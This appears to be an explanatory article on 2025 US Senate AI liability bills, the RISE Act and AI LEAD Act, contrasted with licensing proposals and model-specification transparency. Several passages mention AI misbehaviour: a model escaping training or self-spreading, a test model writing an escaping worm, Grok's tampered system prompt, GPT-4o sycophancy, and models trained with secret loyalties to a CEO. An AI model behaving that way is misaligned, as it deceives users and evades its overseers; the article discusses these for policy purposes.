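# Federal AI liability bills as an alternative to licensing: the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act

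## What liability, licensing and safe harbors are

In 2025, two United States Senate bills proposed to govern artificial intelligence through lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025, or RISE Act (S. 2081), on June 12, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act, or AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), on September 29, and it went to the Committee on the Judiciary. Both bills would change who can sue a developer, meaning whoever makes, trains or substantially modifies an AI system. Neither would require a company to get the government's permission before training or releasing a model. The RISE Act would remove some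 lawsuits in return for disclosure, while the AI LEAD Act would create new ones.

Some of the most ambitious proposals of the previous two years had relied on licensing, which bars anyone from training or releasing a model until a public authority has approved it. The difference between licensing and liability matters most for catastrophic harm (mass death or injury, or damage of about a billion dollars or more), because licensing can stop a dangerous model in advance, while a lawsuit usually starts only after somebody has been hurt.

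### Civil liability

Civil liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and courts enforce it through lawsuits after the harm occurs. A surgeon who amputates the wrong leg can expect to owe the patient money. Lawyers call the wrongful act a tort. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: compensating injured people, deterring others from similar conduct, and punishing wrongdoers. Ordinary damages only compensate the victim, so a defendant who carelessly destroys $3,000 of property may owe $3,000. Courts can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Most tort law in the United States is state law, and judges built much of it case by case, although legislatures now intervene more often than before.

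Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, as when a driver kills someone while looking at a phone. The injured person, or plaintiff, must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury the law recognizes, and that the breach caused the injury. Courts have been reluctant to recognize purely financial losses, such as missed revenue, as injuries.

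Causation has two parts. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the breach must be its proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A driver who runs a red light and hits a cyclist is liable for the cyclist's broken leg, but probably not for a fire in the cyclist's kitchen that evening because nobody came home to turn off the stove. The usual test is whether the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the harm, which is awkward to apply to AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) calls foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept" and predicts that different states will reach different answers when a stranger misuses a model.

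Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not anyone was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbor's pet tiger that bites off your hand and rubble from someone's dynamite. The tiger's owner and the blaster owe compensation even if they took reasonable precautions. The law reserves strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and put others at great risk even when done with care. Building the most powerful AI models might one day qualify, but courts seldom add activities to this category.

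Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. Hawley's example, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, was a toy car that breaks and injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. In the classic form of product liability, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a product that was already defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to show carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014), courts began adopting this strict rule in the 1960s, which made it substantially easier for injured people to recover damages, and many states passed laws from the 1980s that limited recovery again.

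In practice, product liability is a mixture of standards, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues, with some strict and some close to negligence, in proportions that vary from state to state. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, traces part of the shift toward negligence to 1998, when the American Law Institute, whose guidance influences judges, recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness. A plaintiff who challenges a design must now usually point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer version that the maker could have used. For a toy car, that might be one with a sturdier axle, but nobody has settled what it would be for a language model.

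It is also unclear whether an AI system is legally a product. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) notes that American courts traditionally treated software as a service, which often prevented plaintiffs from using strict liability, but recent decisions have allowed product liability claims over software and AI systems to proceed. A federal statute that declared AI a product would speed up that change.

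The general duty of reasonable care already applies to AI companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers, while testing a new model, prompt it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The owners of those machines could plausibly sue for negligence under existing state law. But they could not know in advance how a court would define the company's duty, because there is little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models.

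### Safe harbors and preemption

A safe harbor is protection from liability for those who meet stated conditions. Many states, for example, protect a passer-by who gives first aid in an emergency unless they act recklessly. Hyperdimensional cites COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell phone towers as commercial technologies that developed with some limit on their makers' liability. Whether a safe harbor is a good bargain depends on what the protected party offers in return and how many legal claims the public gives up.

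Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. For example, a state cannot require its own health warning on cigarette packs because a federal statute fixes the wording. Tort law is mainly state law, so any federal bill on AI liability has to address preemption. The drafting makes a large difference because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, a federal statute can displace state law entirely or leave parts of it in force.

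### Licensing: two proposals from 2023 and 2024

Medicine is the familiar model for licensing. A company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. In September 2023, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed something similar for AI. Their plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), was a set of principles, not a bill. It would have required companies to register with a new independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

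To hold a license, a developer would have had to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The licensing body could audit applicants. The framework set no test that a model had to pass and no deadline for a decision, and it seems closer to licensing the company than to approving each model. It required testing before release but had no separate rule on permission to begin a training run. Blumenthal said he hoped to have legislation by the end of that year (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*).

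On April 9, 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group concerned with catastrophic risk, published a much more detailed proposal, a full model bill. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the bill as a "safety net for the digital age". The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through it section by section in *RTFB*.

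The lowest level initially covered systems whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing effort. It placed no restrictions on them. At the next level, a developer had to register a plan before training that stated who would train the system, where, for what purpose and the maximum computing power they would use. The plan also had to include the system's final benchmark scores, which Mowshowitz found odd because training had not yet begun. Monthly tests followed, and if the system reached 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer had to stop training and report it.

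High-concern systems needed permits. A system was high-concern if it had a capability that could pose a major security risk or was at or near the frontier. The four permits covered the hardware, the training run, possession of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Each permit applied to a particular system, and a substantial change required a new application.

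Before permitting training, the agency would have considered the maximum capabilities the developer intended, the explanation of why those would be safe, the plan for halting if the model developed in unexpected ways, and protection against the model escaping during training. Before permitting deployment, it would have considered factors including evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", a plan to monitor it and shut it down, and the danger that it could spread on its own or help someone make biological weapons. A randomly chosen panel of three officials would have had 60 days to decide. Specialized systems such as weather forecasting or fraud detection could use a form of less than two pages. The agency would have had a year to define a fourth, still higher level.

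Mowshowitz supported most of the bill's aims but had doubts about how it would work. The agency would score applications against broad considerations, with few fixed requirements, so a company could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved. He also worried that officials might favor insiders. He thought the bill allowed appeals of the wrong decisions, because a refused company could go to an appeal board and then to the courts, while the most important error to avoid was approving a dangerous model. Others objected to the whole idea. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would restrict companies before they had done anything wrong. The bill had no congressional sponsor at its release, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible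 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

### Why liability looked like the lighter alternative

Both licensing plans also included liability. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies, and the Center for AI Policy's bill provided for strict liability with possible punitive damages. The idea that liability might be enough without licensing came from people who disliked licensing. In 2023 Reason, a libertarian magazine, contrasted liability with licensing and quoted Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, as saying that "duty of care has worked in other areas" and seemed to suit AI fairly well.

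One advantage of liability over licensing is that courts already exist, so Congress need not create an agency, staff it with people who understand frontier models and keep the companies from capturing it. Courts also act after harm, on the facts of one case, an advantage Weil (2025) emphasizes in *The Case for AI Liability*. An approval system needs officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones in advance, and experts disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. Liability doesn't require anyone to settle that disagreement first, because a company that believes its model is safe can release it and pays damages if it is wrong.

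Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the company. A regulator has to decide which tests and safeguards to require, while a developer that expects to pay for accidents has reason to find the cheapest effective ones itself, using knowledge the regulator lacks. That incentive may not be strong enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues see real value in tort law, but they would choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one, and they treat lawsuits mainly as a stopgap until Congress acts.

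Liability is therefore "lighter" in the sense that the government does less of the work. It could still be a heavy burden for the company, which under a strict liability rule may owe damages even after taking every reasonable precaution. Politicians can also support both liability and licensing. Hawley sponsored the AI LEAD Act the same month he and Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring federal clearance for the most advanced systems, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

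### Two bills, two directions

Suppose a doctor uses an AI system to read a scan, the system misses a tumor, and the delay in diagnosis harms the patient. The doctor may be liable for malpractice. The two Senate bills differ on the developer's liability.

The RISE Act could make an AI developer immune from liability for errors that occur while a learned professional is serving a client. A learned professional is a licensed practitioner, such as a doctor or engineer, who owes clients a duty of care and uses independent judgment. In exchange, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, tests, intended uses, limits and safeguards, and a model specification, which contains the instructions and guiding documents that set the model's intended behavior. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses. It loses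 the protection if it engages in reckless or willful misconduct. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that this protection amounted to "blanket immunity" and said that licensed professionals remain ultimately responsible for their advice.

Under the AI LEAD Act, the same patient would gain a federal claim against the developer, even if the developer had published a model card. The bill treats AI systems as products and lets individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court. The patient could argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system or warning about it, or that the developer is strictly liable because the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous.

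The bills also differ on state law. Where the RISE Act's safe harbor applies, it overrides the patient's state-law claims against the developer, except claims such as fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The AI LEAD Act overrides state law only where the two conflict, and lets states adopt stronger protections.

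## The RISE Act: immunity for developers who publish model specifications

The U.S. Senate text of the RISE Act has six sections, and section 4 sets out all the terms for exchanging disclosure for immunity. No agency reviews the documents or grants the immunity. If a patient sued over a missed diagnosis, the developer would raise the safe harbor as a defense, and a court would decide whether the developer had met the conditions. A developer can also choose to publish nothing and remain subject to ordinary tort law.

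### Who qualifies

The bill uses the definition of artificial intelligence in the U.S. Code (2024), which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. This includes general-purpose chatbots and narrow programs that look for fractures in X-rays. Unlike the Center for AI Policy's licensing proposal, the bill has no threshold for computing power, so a two-person startup could claim the same protection as the largest AI company.

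The definition of a developer is broad too. It includes anyone who creates, trains or modifies an AI product, anyone who controls its design or intended uses, and anyone who sells it under their own brand, even if somebody else built the technology. One product can therefore have several developers. If an AI company trains a language model and a medical software firm turns it into a tool that drafts radiology reports, both are developers, and each would have to meet the conditions to be immune. But the software firm may not know how the AI company trained the model, and the bill has no rule for that situation. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) predicts that engineers would have to confirm that every upstream supplier had published its documents before a system went live.

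The immunity also depends on who was using the product. Doctors, lawyers and civil engineers generally qualify as learned professionals, but most software engineers don't because they need no license. The professional must also be using the product to serve a client, so the immunity can apply when a lawyer asks a chatbot about a client's contract, but not when she asks about her own rash.

Immunity also requires the professional to exercise "independent professional judgment" when using the tool. A radiologist who approves every AI finding without looking at the images arguably fails this test, and a patient could argue that the developer then loses its immunity. If that argument succeeded, the developer's protection would depend on how each doctor uses the tool. The developer of a tool that issues diagnoses with no radiologist involved would have no protection. The bill fits the current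 arrangement that *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes, in which AI suggests a diagnosis and a radiologist confirms or rejects it. It would cover fewer AI mistakes if AI systems took over more of the work.

### What the developer must publish

The developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deploying the product and keep both up to date afterwards.

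A radiology tool's model card might state which hospitals supplied the training scans, what share of tumors the tool missed in testing, and that nobody tested it on children.

The bill doesn't specify how detailed the model card must be. It requires the card to be consistent with industry standards and at least as rigorous as the cards of "industry peers". This could improve disclosure, because a company that publishes careful test results raises the standard its competitors must meet. The requirement could also fail completely if every company publishes a card with little detail. The bill doesn't identify the relevant peers either. A small maker of radiology software could plausibly compare its card with those of other radiology software makers or with that of the company that built the underlying model, and those cards might be very different.

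The model specification is the more unusual document. The bill limits it to instructions a developer supplies that materially influence the product's outputs across users or sessions, and lists materials that qualify.

The bill covers the system prompt, which is the text a company puts before a user's question to tell the model how to behave. Users normally can't see it. If a medical chatbot's prompt tells the model to recommend the company's own clinics, a doctor reading its advice would want to know. The bill also covers other hidden text and images that the product receives. Read literally, that might include a patient's records if the software feeds them to the model in the background, and publishing those would be unreasonable. The reference to instructions "supplied by a developer" probably prevents this reading.

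The specification also includes any constitution (a written statement of how a model should behave) or similar guiding document that the developer used in training. The bill expressly covers automated training in which one AI system trains another. Without that language, a company might argue that it had no instructions to disclose because another model did the training.

Finally, the developer must publish the instructions, rubrics and other guidance it gave to human raters, the people who grade a model's answers so that the developer can train the model on their grades. These instructions can matter as much as the system prompt, but they are not visible in the finished product, and a rule that covered only system prompts would not reveal them. For example, if a company tells its raters to mark down radiology reports that raise false alarms, the resulting tool might fail to report doubtful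 spots on a scan, even if its system prompt includes an instruction to be thorough.

The definition seems written for language models. A traditional image-recognition program has no system prompt or constitution, so its specification might contain little beyond the guidelines for the people who labeled its training scans. Even a full specification shows only how the developer intended the model to behave. A reader would have to judge whether it does so from the test results in the model card.

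### Redactions and warnings

A developer may redact only those parts of the model specification that would reveal trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product. At the time of each redaction, the developer must explain in writing why the information is a trade secret. The bill does not provide for redactions to the model card, but the developer writes the card and so has some control over how much it reveals.

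If the radiology tool's system prompt contained a clever method for matching scans to insurance billing codes, the developer could redact the method and explain that competitors would copy it. It couldn't redact an instruction to leave out findings below a certain level of confidence, however commercially valuable, because that instruction affects whether the tool reports a tumor. The developer would have to publish the instruction or give up the immunity. No official would check redactions in advance, so a developer might learn that it had redacted too much only when a judge reviewed the document after an injury.

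The RISE Act has no exception for security. VentureBeat points out that public prompts and published failure modes help professionals but also show attackers more of the system's weaknesses. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by Dean Ball (2025), who writes Hyperdimensional, would let developers redact for cybersecurity, public safety or national security as well as trade secrecy, as long as they kept an unredacted copy for five years. It also defines a model specification more narrowly, as a document that sets out the system's intended behavior, without the actual prompts and rater instructions. The RISE Act would make more information public, but some developers may decide that immunity is not worth that much disclosure.

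The separate warnings to learned professionals must be "clear and conspicuous". For radiology, the list of known failures could be long. According to *Radiologist burnout*, AI systems that interpret scans struggle with poor input data, atypical patterns and rare lesions. A useful warning would have to be more specific than that, for example that the tool misses small tumors near the collarbone, because a radiologist can't tell what to check from a general statement that AI can make mistakes.

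### What the developer gets

The bill bars the claim against a developer that meets these conditions, rather than only capping damages or making them harder to win.

The bill defines "error" in two ways. It can be an output, action, recommendation or material omission that is false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. It can also be a failure to do something that the product expressly or implicitly represents itself as able to do. A tool's failure to detect a tumor would probably meet both definitions.

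The word "foresee" strengthens the immunity because it extends the protection to foreseeable harm, whereas foreseeability helps the injured person in an ordinary negligence case. A company that should have realized its tool would miss tumors, and carelessly released it anyway, would still have the safe harbor.

The safe harbor does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct. The bill defines neither term, but recklessness in tort law usually means consciously disregarding a serious risk. A developer that tested its tool too little was probably negligent but not reckless, so the safe harbor would protect it. If the developer saw the tool miss half the tumors in testing and sold it anyway, it was probably reckless and would be liable. Much of the litigation under the bill would be about cases between these two.

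Claims based on fraud or knowing misrepresentation also survive. One of the bill's two kinds of error is a product's failure to do what it is represented as able to do, so a developer that carelessly exaggerates its tool's accuracy may keep its immunity. The patient can sue if the developer knows that the figure is false.

The bill also would not affect claims about use outside professional practice. A patient who uploads his own scan to a chatbot at home and gets false reassurance could still bring any claim that state law allows. If his doctor had uploaded it to the same chatbot, the developer could be immune. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025) gives self-driving vehicles as another use that the bill would not affect.

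The immunity also covers lawsuits by people who aren't clients. If an engineer uses an AI product to design a bridge for a city, and the bridge collapses because the product miscalculated a load, the client is the city. An injured driver never hired the engineer and had no chance to read a model card. The wording of the safe harbor would still block the driver's claim against the developer, because the error occurred while a learned professional was serving a client.

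People harmed by an error could still sue the professional. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* explains that radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI, and that liability generally depends on whether they met the standard of care. But a radiologist can use a tool sensibly, examine the images with ordinary skill and still miss a tumor that the tool should have caught. In that case the radiologist has committed no malpractice and the developer is immune, so the patient may have nobody to sue, and the bill creates no fund to compensate such patients.

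Radiologists might not like the arrangement either. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible when an AI system caused harm, and another 41% favored sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. The RISE Act would rule out shared responsibility in the cases it covers. Doctors may also come under pressure to use these tools. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that they could be liable for ignoring AI if it becomes part of the ordinary standard of care.

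### The 30-day update rule

The bill gives developers 30 days to update their documents after they deploy a new version or discover "a new and material failure mode". Missing the deadline ends the immunity only if the failure to update is the proximate cause of a harm that occurs after the deadline.

If a developer discovers on March 1 that its radiology tool misses small brain bleeds on images from one make of scanner, it has until March 31 to update its documents.

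On March 20, a woman with a head injury has a scan on one of these machines. The developer hasn't published anything about the flaw. The tool reports no bleeding, the radiologist agrees, and the woman goes home and has a seizure that night. The update rule doesn't help her, because the deadline is still eleven days away. Her best argument is probably that the developer was reckless, because it knew its tool was missing brain bleeds and let hospitals keep using it for almost three weeks without a warning. A court might accept that, especially if the developer could easily have emailed the hospitals.

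On April 10, after the deadline has passed, the same thing happens to another patient, and the developer still hasn't updated anything. If the warning would have led the radiologist to examine the images more carefully, the missing update caused the injury and the developer loses its immunity. The patient can then bring an ordinary tort claim, but he still has to prove it.

Suppose instead that the April 10 scan came from a different make of scanner and the tool missed the bleed for an unrelated reason. The developer is just as late, but it keeps its immunity because a warning about the first scanner would have made no difference. The same may be true if the radiologist never read the documentation. VentureBeat reports that a developer loses immunity if it misses the deadline, but the bill's rule is less strict.

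Requiring this causal link is sensible because without it, a company could lose its protection over a late document that had nothing to do with anyone's injury. But the requirement also weakens the deadline, since a developer that misses it pays only if someone gets hurt and a court finds that the missing update caused the injury. The deadline runs from when the developer discovers a flaw, not from when it should have discovered it, so a company that doesn't look for problems may never face one. The main check on this is the model card, which must describe the developer's evaluations as rigorously as its peers describe theirs.

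Injuries that develop slowly are harder to date. If the tool misses a tumor on March 20, most of the harm may occur as the tumor grows over the following months. A patient could argue that an update by March 31 would have led the hospital to recheck recent scans, and that the harm after that date therefore resulted from the missing update. The bill doesn't settle whether this argument would succeed.

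Some of the drafting is also loose. To qualify for the safe harbor, a developer must "continuously" maintain its model card and specification. A patient could argue that a developer with outdated documents never qualified, even if the missing update did not cause the injury. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would make the more specific 30-day update rule largely redundant. That rule also refers to documentation "described in subsection (a)(1)", but the warnings to professionals are in subsection (a)(2).

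Under the RISE Act, a developer must publish the documents for a new product before deploying it, but has 30 days after deployment to publish them for a new version of an existing product. The bill has no test for telling the two apart, so a developer could release a much more capable model as a new version and take the extra 30 days.

### Lummis's case for the bill

Senator Cynthia Lummis presented the bill as a trade between developers and professionals. In her office's announcement, she argued that current liability rules discourage innovation because developers face lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly. Standards also vary from state to state, which her office said creates uncertainty and discourages investment in "professional-grade AI". The announcement gives no example of a product that a company delayed or abandoned for this reason.

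She also argued that the bill would increase transparency. "We can't let labs write the rules in the shadows," she wrote in an X post quoted by VentureBeat, and she called for public, enforceable standards. Professionals need to know what a tool can and can't do before they rely on it, and her bill would give developers a financial reason to tell them. VentureBeat summarizes her position as reciprocity, in which developers must be transparent, professionals must exercise judgment, and neither should be punished for honest mistakes after doing their part.

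The bill's text matches this description only in part. It protects developers from liability for their mistakes but leaves professionals subject to existing malpractice law. Lummis's office emphasized the duty to check AI outputs, but that duty already exists and the bill leaves it in place. The text also covers more than "professional-grade" products. A general-purpose chatbot would qualify if a lawyer used it for a client and its developer had met the conditions.

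Her argument depends most on professionals being able to catch an AI system's mistakes if they have enough information about it. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, disputes this for medicine. He cites a growing body of research showing that physicians and other providers are poorly prepared to do this, and he thinks that giving physicians final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology". If he is right, publishing a model specification won't be enough. A radiologist with a long queue of scans is unlikely to study a developer's instructions to its raters, though researchers or a hospital's purchasing department might.

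The bill's immunity covers only errors in professional services, but its findings, which explain why Congress is acting and impose no duties, go well beyond medicine and law. They note that industry leaders have discussed artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, terms for AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities in all areas, and they refer to systems that "may significantly impact the future of human civilization". VentureBeat reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose policy lead co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, advised Lummis's office on the draft, which may explain why the findings are broader than the immunity.

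The broader findings make more sense as a reason for requiring disclosure than for granting immunity. A developer that wants immunity when doctors use its general-purpose model must make the specification public, and the same constitution and rater instructions may shape how the model behaves for all its other users. The public could therefore learn how a company is trying to steer its most powerful model, but only if the company chooses to publish the specification in exchange for protection from malpractice-related lawsuits.

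The RISE Act was to take effect on December 1, 2025, and apply to conduct from that day on, but the date passed without a vote on the bill. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no action on the bill after its introduction.

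## How safety groups and others judged the RISE Act

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that advised Senator Lummis's office on the RISE Act, forecasts how superintelligence might arrive. Its researchers want outsiders to be able to see what goals and loyalties a company is trying to give a powerful AI system, and a model specification is the obvious place to look for them. This concern has little to do with malpractice.

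### The case for public specifications

The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* opens with a scandal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had started answering unrelated questions with rants about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Grok's own answers, which may be unreliable, someone had added a line to its system prompt telling it to accept the claim as real and bring it up even when nobody had asked. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published the prompt. Earlier, someone had instructed Grok not to mention Musk's role in spreading misinformation.

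The prompt is the easiest place to tamper with a model, and publishing it makes such tampering hard to hide. But a company with a long-term plan to sway public opinion could build the bias in during training, and the prompt wouldn't reveal it. The AI Futures Project therefore also wants companies to publish the specification, the document that researchers and other AI systems use to produce training examples. It doesn't ask for the examples themselves, because there are too many for anyone to sort through.

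In the short term, the group worries about chatbots that quietly steer users toward their owner's opinions or an advertiser's antidepressant. It worries more that a few people could use superintelligence to take power. The group runs wargames in which players act out a struggle over such systems, and the outcome of the crisis sometimes depends on a line in the specification. One version might require the AI to "always follow orders from your parent company's CEO", even against its usual ethical rules. Another might require it to follow company decisions only when they go through normal procedures and are legal. If the specification is public, people outside the company can object to the first version before anyone relies on it.

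Calls for AI companies to disclose more about their models predate the RISE Act. In October 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Dean Ball, then a policy analyst, published a joint proposal, reprinted as the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a few weeks earlier, but agreed that the public knew too little about what AI companies were building. They wanted companies to disclose when a model in development reached a major new capability, and to publish their specifications and their safety cases, which are arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers.

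Kokotajlo and Ball gave three reasons for publishing specifications. Users could tell whether a strange behavior was intended, and researchers could collect and study the unintended ones. More readers would also find more mistakes, as with open-source code. The reason they considered most important was democratic. They argued that as AI systems spread through the economy and government, people deserve to know what principles companies are training them to follow.

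Some evidence supports the first of these benefits. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became sycophantic. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, points out that this behavior conflicted with what OpenAI intended. The company's public specification prohibits sycophancy, so users could see that the flattery was a fault rather than company policy.

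Kokotajlo and Ball proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment, and they offered companies no immunity in return. The RISE Act included only one of the four, the specification, and offered immunity in exchange for it.

### A tentative endorsement

When Lummis introduced the bill, Kokotajlo wrote that his team "tentatively endorse[s]" it, VentureBeat reported. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, a newsletter issue mostly about a similarly named New York bill, also reported the consultation and the endorsement. The bill included much of what the group had asked for. Its definition of a model specification covers both the system prompt, through which a model can be biased quickly, and the documents used in training, through which it can be biased more slowly.

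Kokotajlo had three reservations. A company can opt out by accepting liability and keeping its specification secret. The 30 days a developer has to publish its updates could be too long in a crisis. Companies might also redact too much by claiming it is intellectual property.

The opt-out looks like the most serious of these. The immunity is most valuable to companies that sell to hospitals, law firms and engineers. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own research gains nothing from it, because no learned professional is using that model to serve a client. Yet the AI Futures Project most fears a powerful model working in secret for its owner. A company with something to hide would also have the strongest reason to choose secrecy over immunity, and it would lose only its protection from malpractice-related claims.

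The delay matters most for system prompts, which a company can change in minutes. A company could tell its chatbot to favor one candidate in the last week of an election and remove the instruction the day after the vote. The published prompt would then be accurate again before the 30-day deadline arrived.

Kokotajlo suggested making companies explain why each redaction serves the public interest. The bill only requires them to explain why the information is a trade secret. But the bill is stricter about what can be redacted than his group, the AI Futures Project, wanted. The group accepts that a specification might one day list especially dangerous bomb-making techniques that the model must never mention, and that publishing the list would be foolish. It would let the company redact the list if the company explained why and outside experts vouched for the contents. The RISE Act allows redactions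 only for trade secrets unrelated to safety, so a company with such a list would have to publish it or give up the immunity.

The group has since become much more ambitious. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* recommends making nearly all frontier AI research public, including algorithms, code and experiments, while keeping model weights and some training data secret. The plan assumes an agreement between the United States and China to make AI development safe. It would let independent experts examine the evidence behind a company's safety case, which a specification alone does not provide. However, secret projects could copy the algorithms, and the plan very roughly estimates that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak.

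### Documents without audits

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, warned that model cards may mislead people without independent audits. A hospital might trust a tool because its card reports excellent results, even though the developer chose the tests and wrote up the results itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation already had a low opinion of the industry's disclosures. Its 2025 paper *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* scored seven leading models on 21 measures. The six closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, scored between 19.4 and 62.5 out of 100. The RISE Act measures a developer's model card against those of its peers, so disclosures this weak would set a low standard.

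Specifications have the same weakness. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that they are useful only if the public has evidence that models follow them. Without that evidence, people may trust a model that ignores its specification, and a company can answer public criticism by rewriting the document without changing the model. He wants developers to test every behavior in the specification, report the results before and after release, and keep a public list of serious violations. He also mentions a suggestion that hardware could certify that the published system prompt is the one running.

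Chan's hardest objection for the AI Futures Project to answer is that a company is unlikely to disclose a secret loyalty in its published specification. The group replies that companies have reasons not to lie outright. A CEO who published one specification and trained the model on another would need the employees who did the training to stay silent. With good whistleblower laws, one of them could report the deception and collect a reward, and the company would face at least a charge of securities fraud. This is a reasonable reply, since large companies lie less often than they withhold information. But it relies on whistleblower protection, which the RISE Act doesn't provide. The bill does allow claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, which gives developers some reason to be truthful, but someone would have to discover the lie before bringing a claim.

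Hamid Ekbia, a professor at Syracuse University, objected that the bill moves the risk onto professionals. Lummis replies that licensed professionals are already responsible for their advice and that disclosure helps them choose their tools. But in many states, a doctor who loses a malpractice case can ask another wrongdoer to pay part of the damages, and a developer immune from the patient's claim would probably be immune from the doctor's as well. Ekbia's objection is therefore stronger about who pays damages than about who has legal duties, and malpractice insurers would have good reason to agree with him.

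Public Citizen, the Tech Justice Law Project, the Center for Humane Technology and the main trial lawyers' association appear to have made no public statement about the RISE Act. The bill never had a cosponsor or a hearing, so they may have seen no need to oppose it.

### Ball's alternative: a duty to publish

In the autumn of 2025, after working in the Trump administration, Ball published a draft statute that would simply require large companies to publish their specifications. He explained it in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. The draft is based on the view that lawsuits under existing law work better for AI than licensing or fixed regulations, and it leaves that law unchanged. The patient with the missed tumor would keep any claim they already had against the developer under state law.

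The duty would apply to developers whose language models are mainly for children, and to developers that have at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and whose products minors might foreseeably use. Each developer would have to describe the principles that govern the model, the rules that no user can override, and what the model does when instructions conflict. It would also have to explain how it uses the specification in training, and keep a public archive of old versions with the reasons for each change. A separate annex would cover protections for children.

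Ball's draft requires an update before any material change in features or intended use, while the RISE Act allows 30 days afterwards. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, would enforce the duty and could seek civil penalties even if nobody had been injured. The draft removes Kokotajlo's first reservation, because a company could no longer keep information secret by accepting liability.

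A second duty would require companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years to publish a safety framework. The framework would explain how they test for catastrophic risks, what results would make them stop training or deployment, and how they manage dangers from models they use only internally. Ball separated the two duties because they suit different businesses. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, probably has enough users that it would have to publish a specification, but it doesn't spend enough to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence, a startup that plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence, spends heavily and has no users, so it would have to publish only the framework.

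That second example shows a gap, because a company could train a superintelligent system to obey its founder and never have to publish a specification, as long as it had no public product. The RISE Act has the same gap, since such a company would not need immunity from lawsuits by professionals' clients. Ball's narrower specification would also reveal less than Lummis's.

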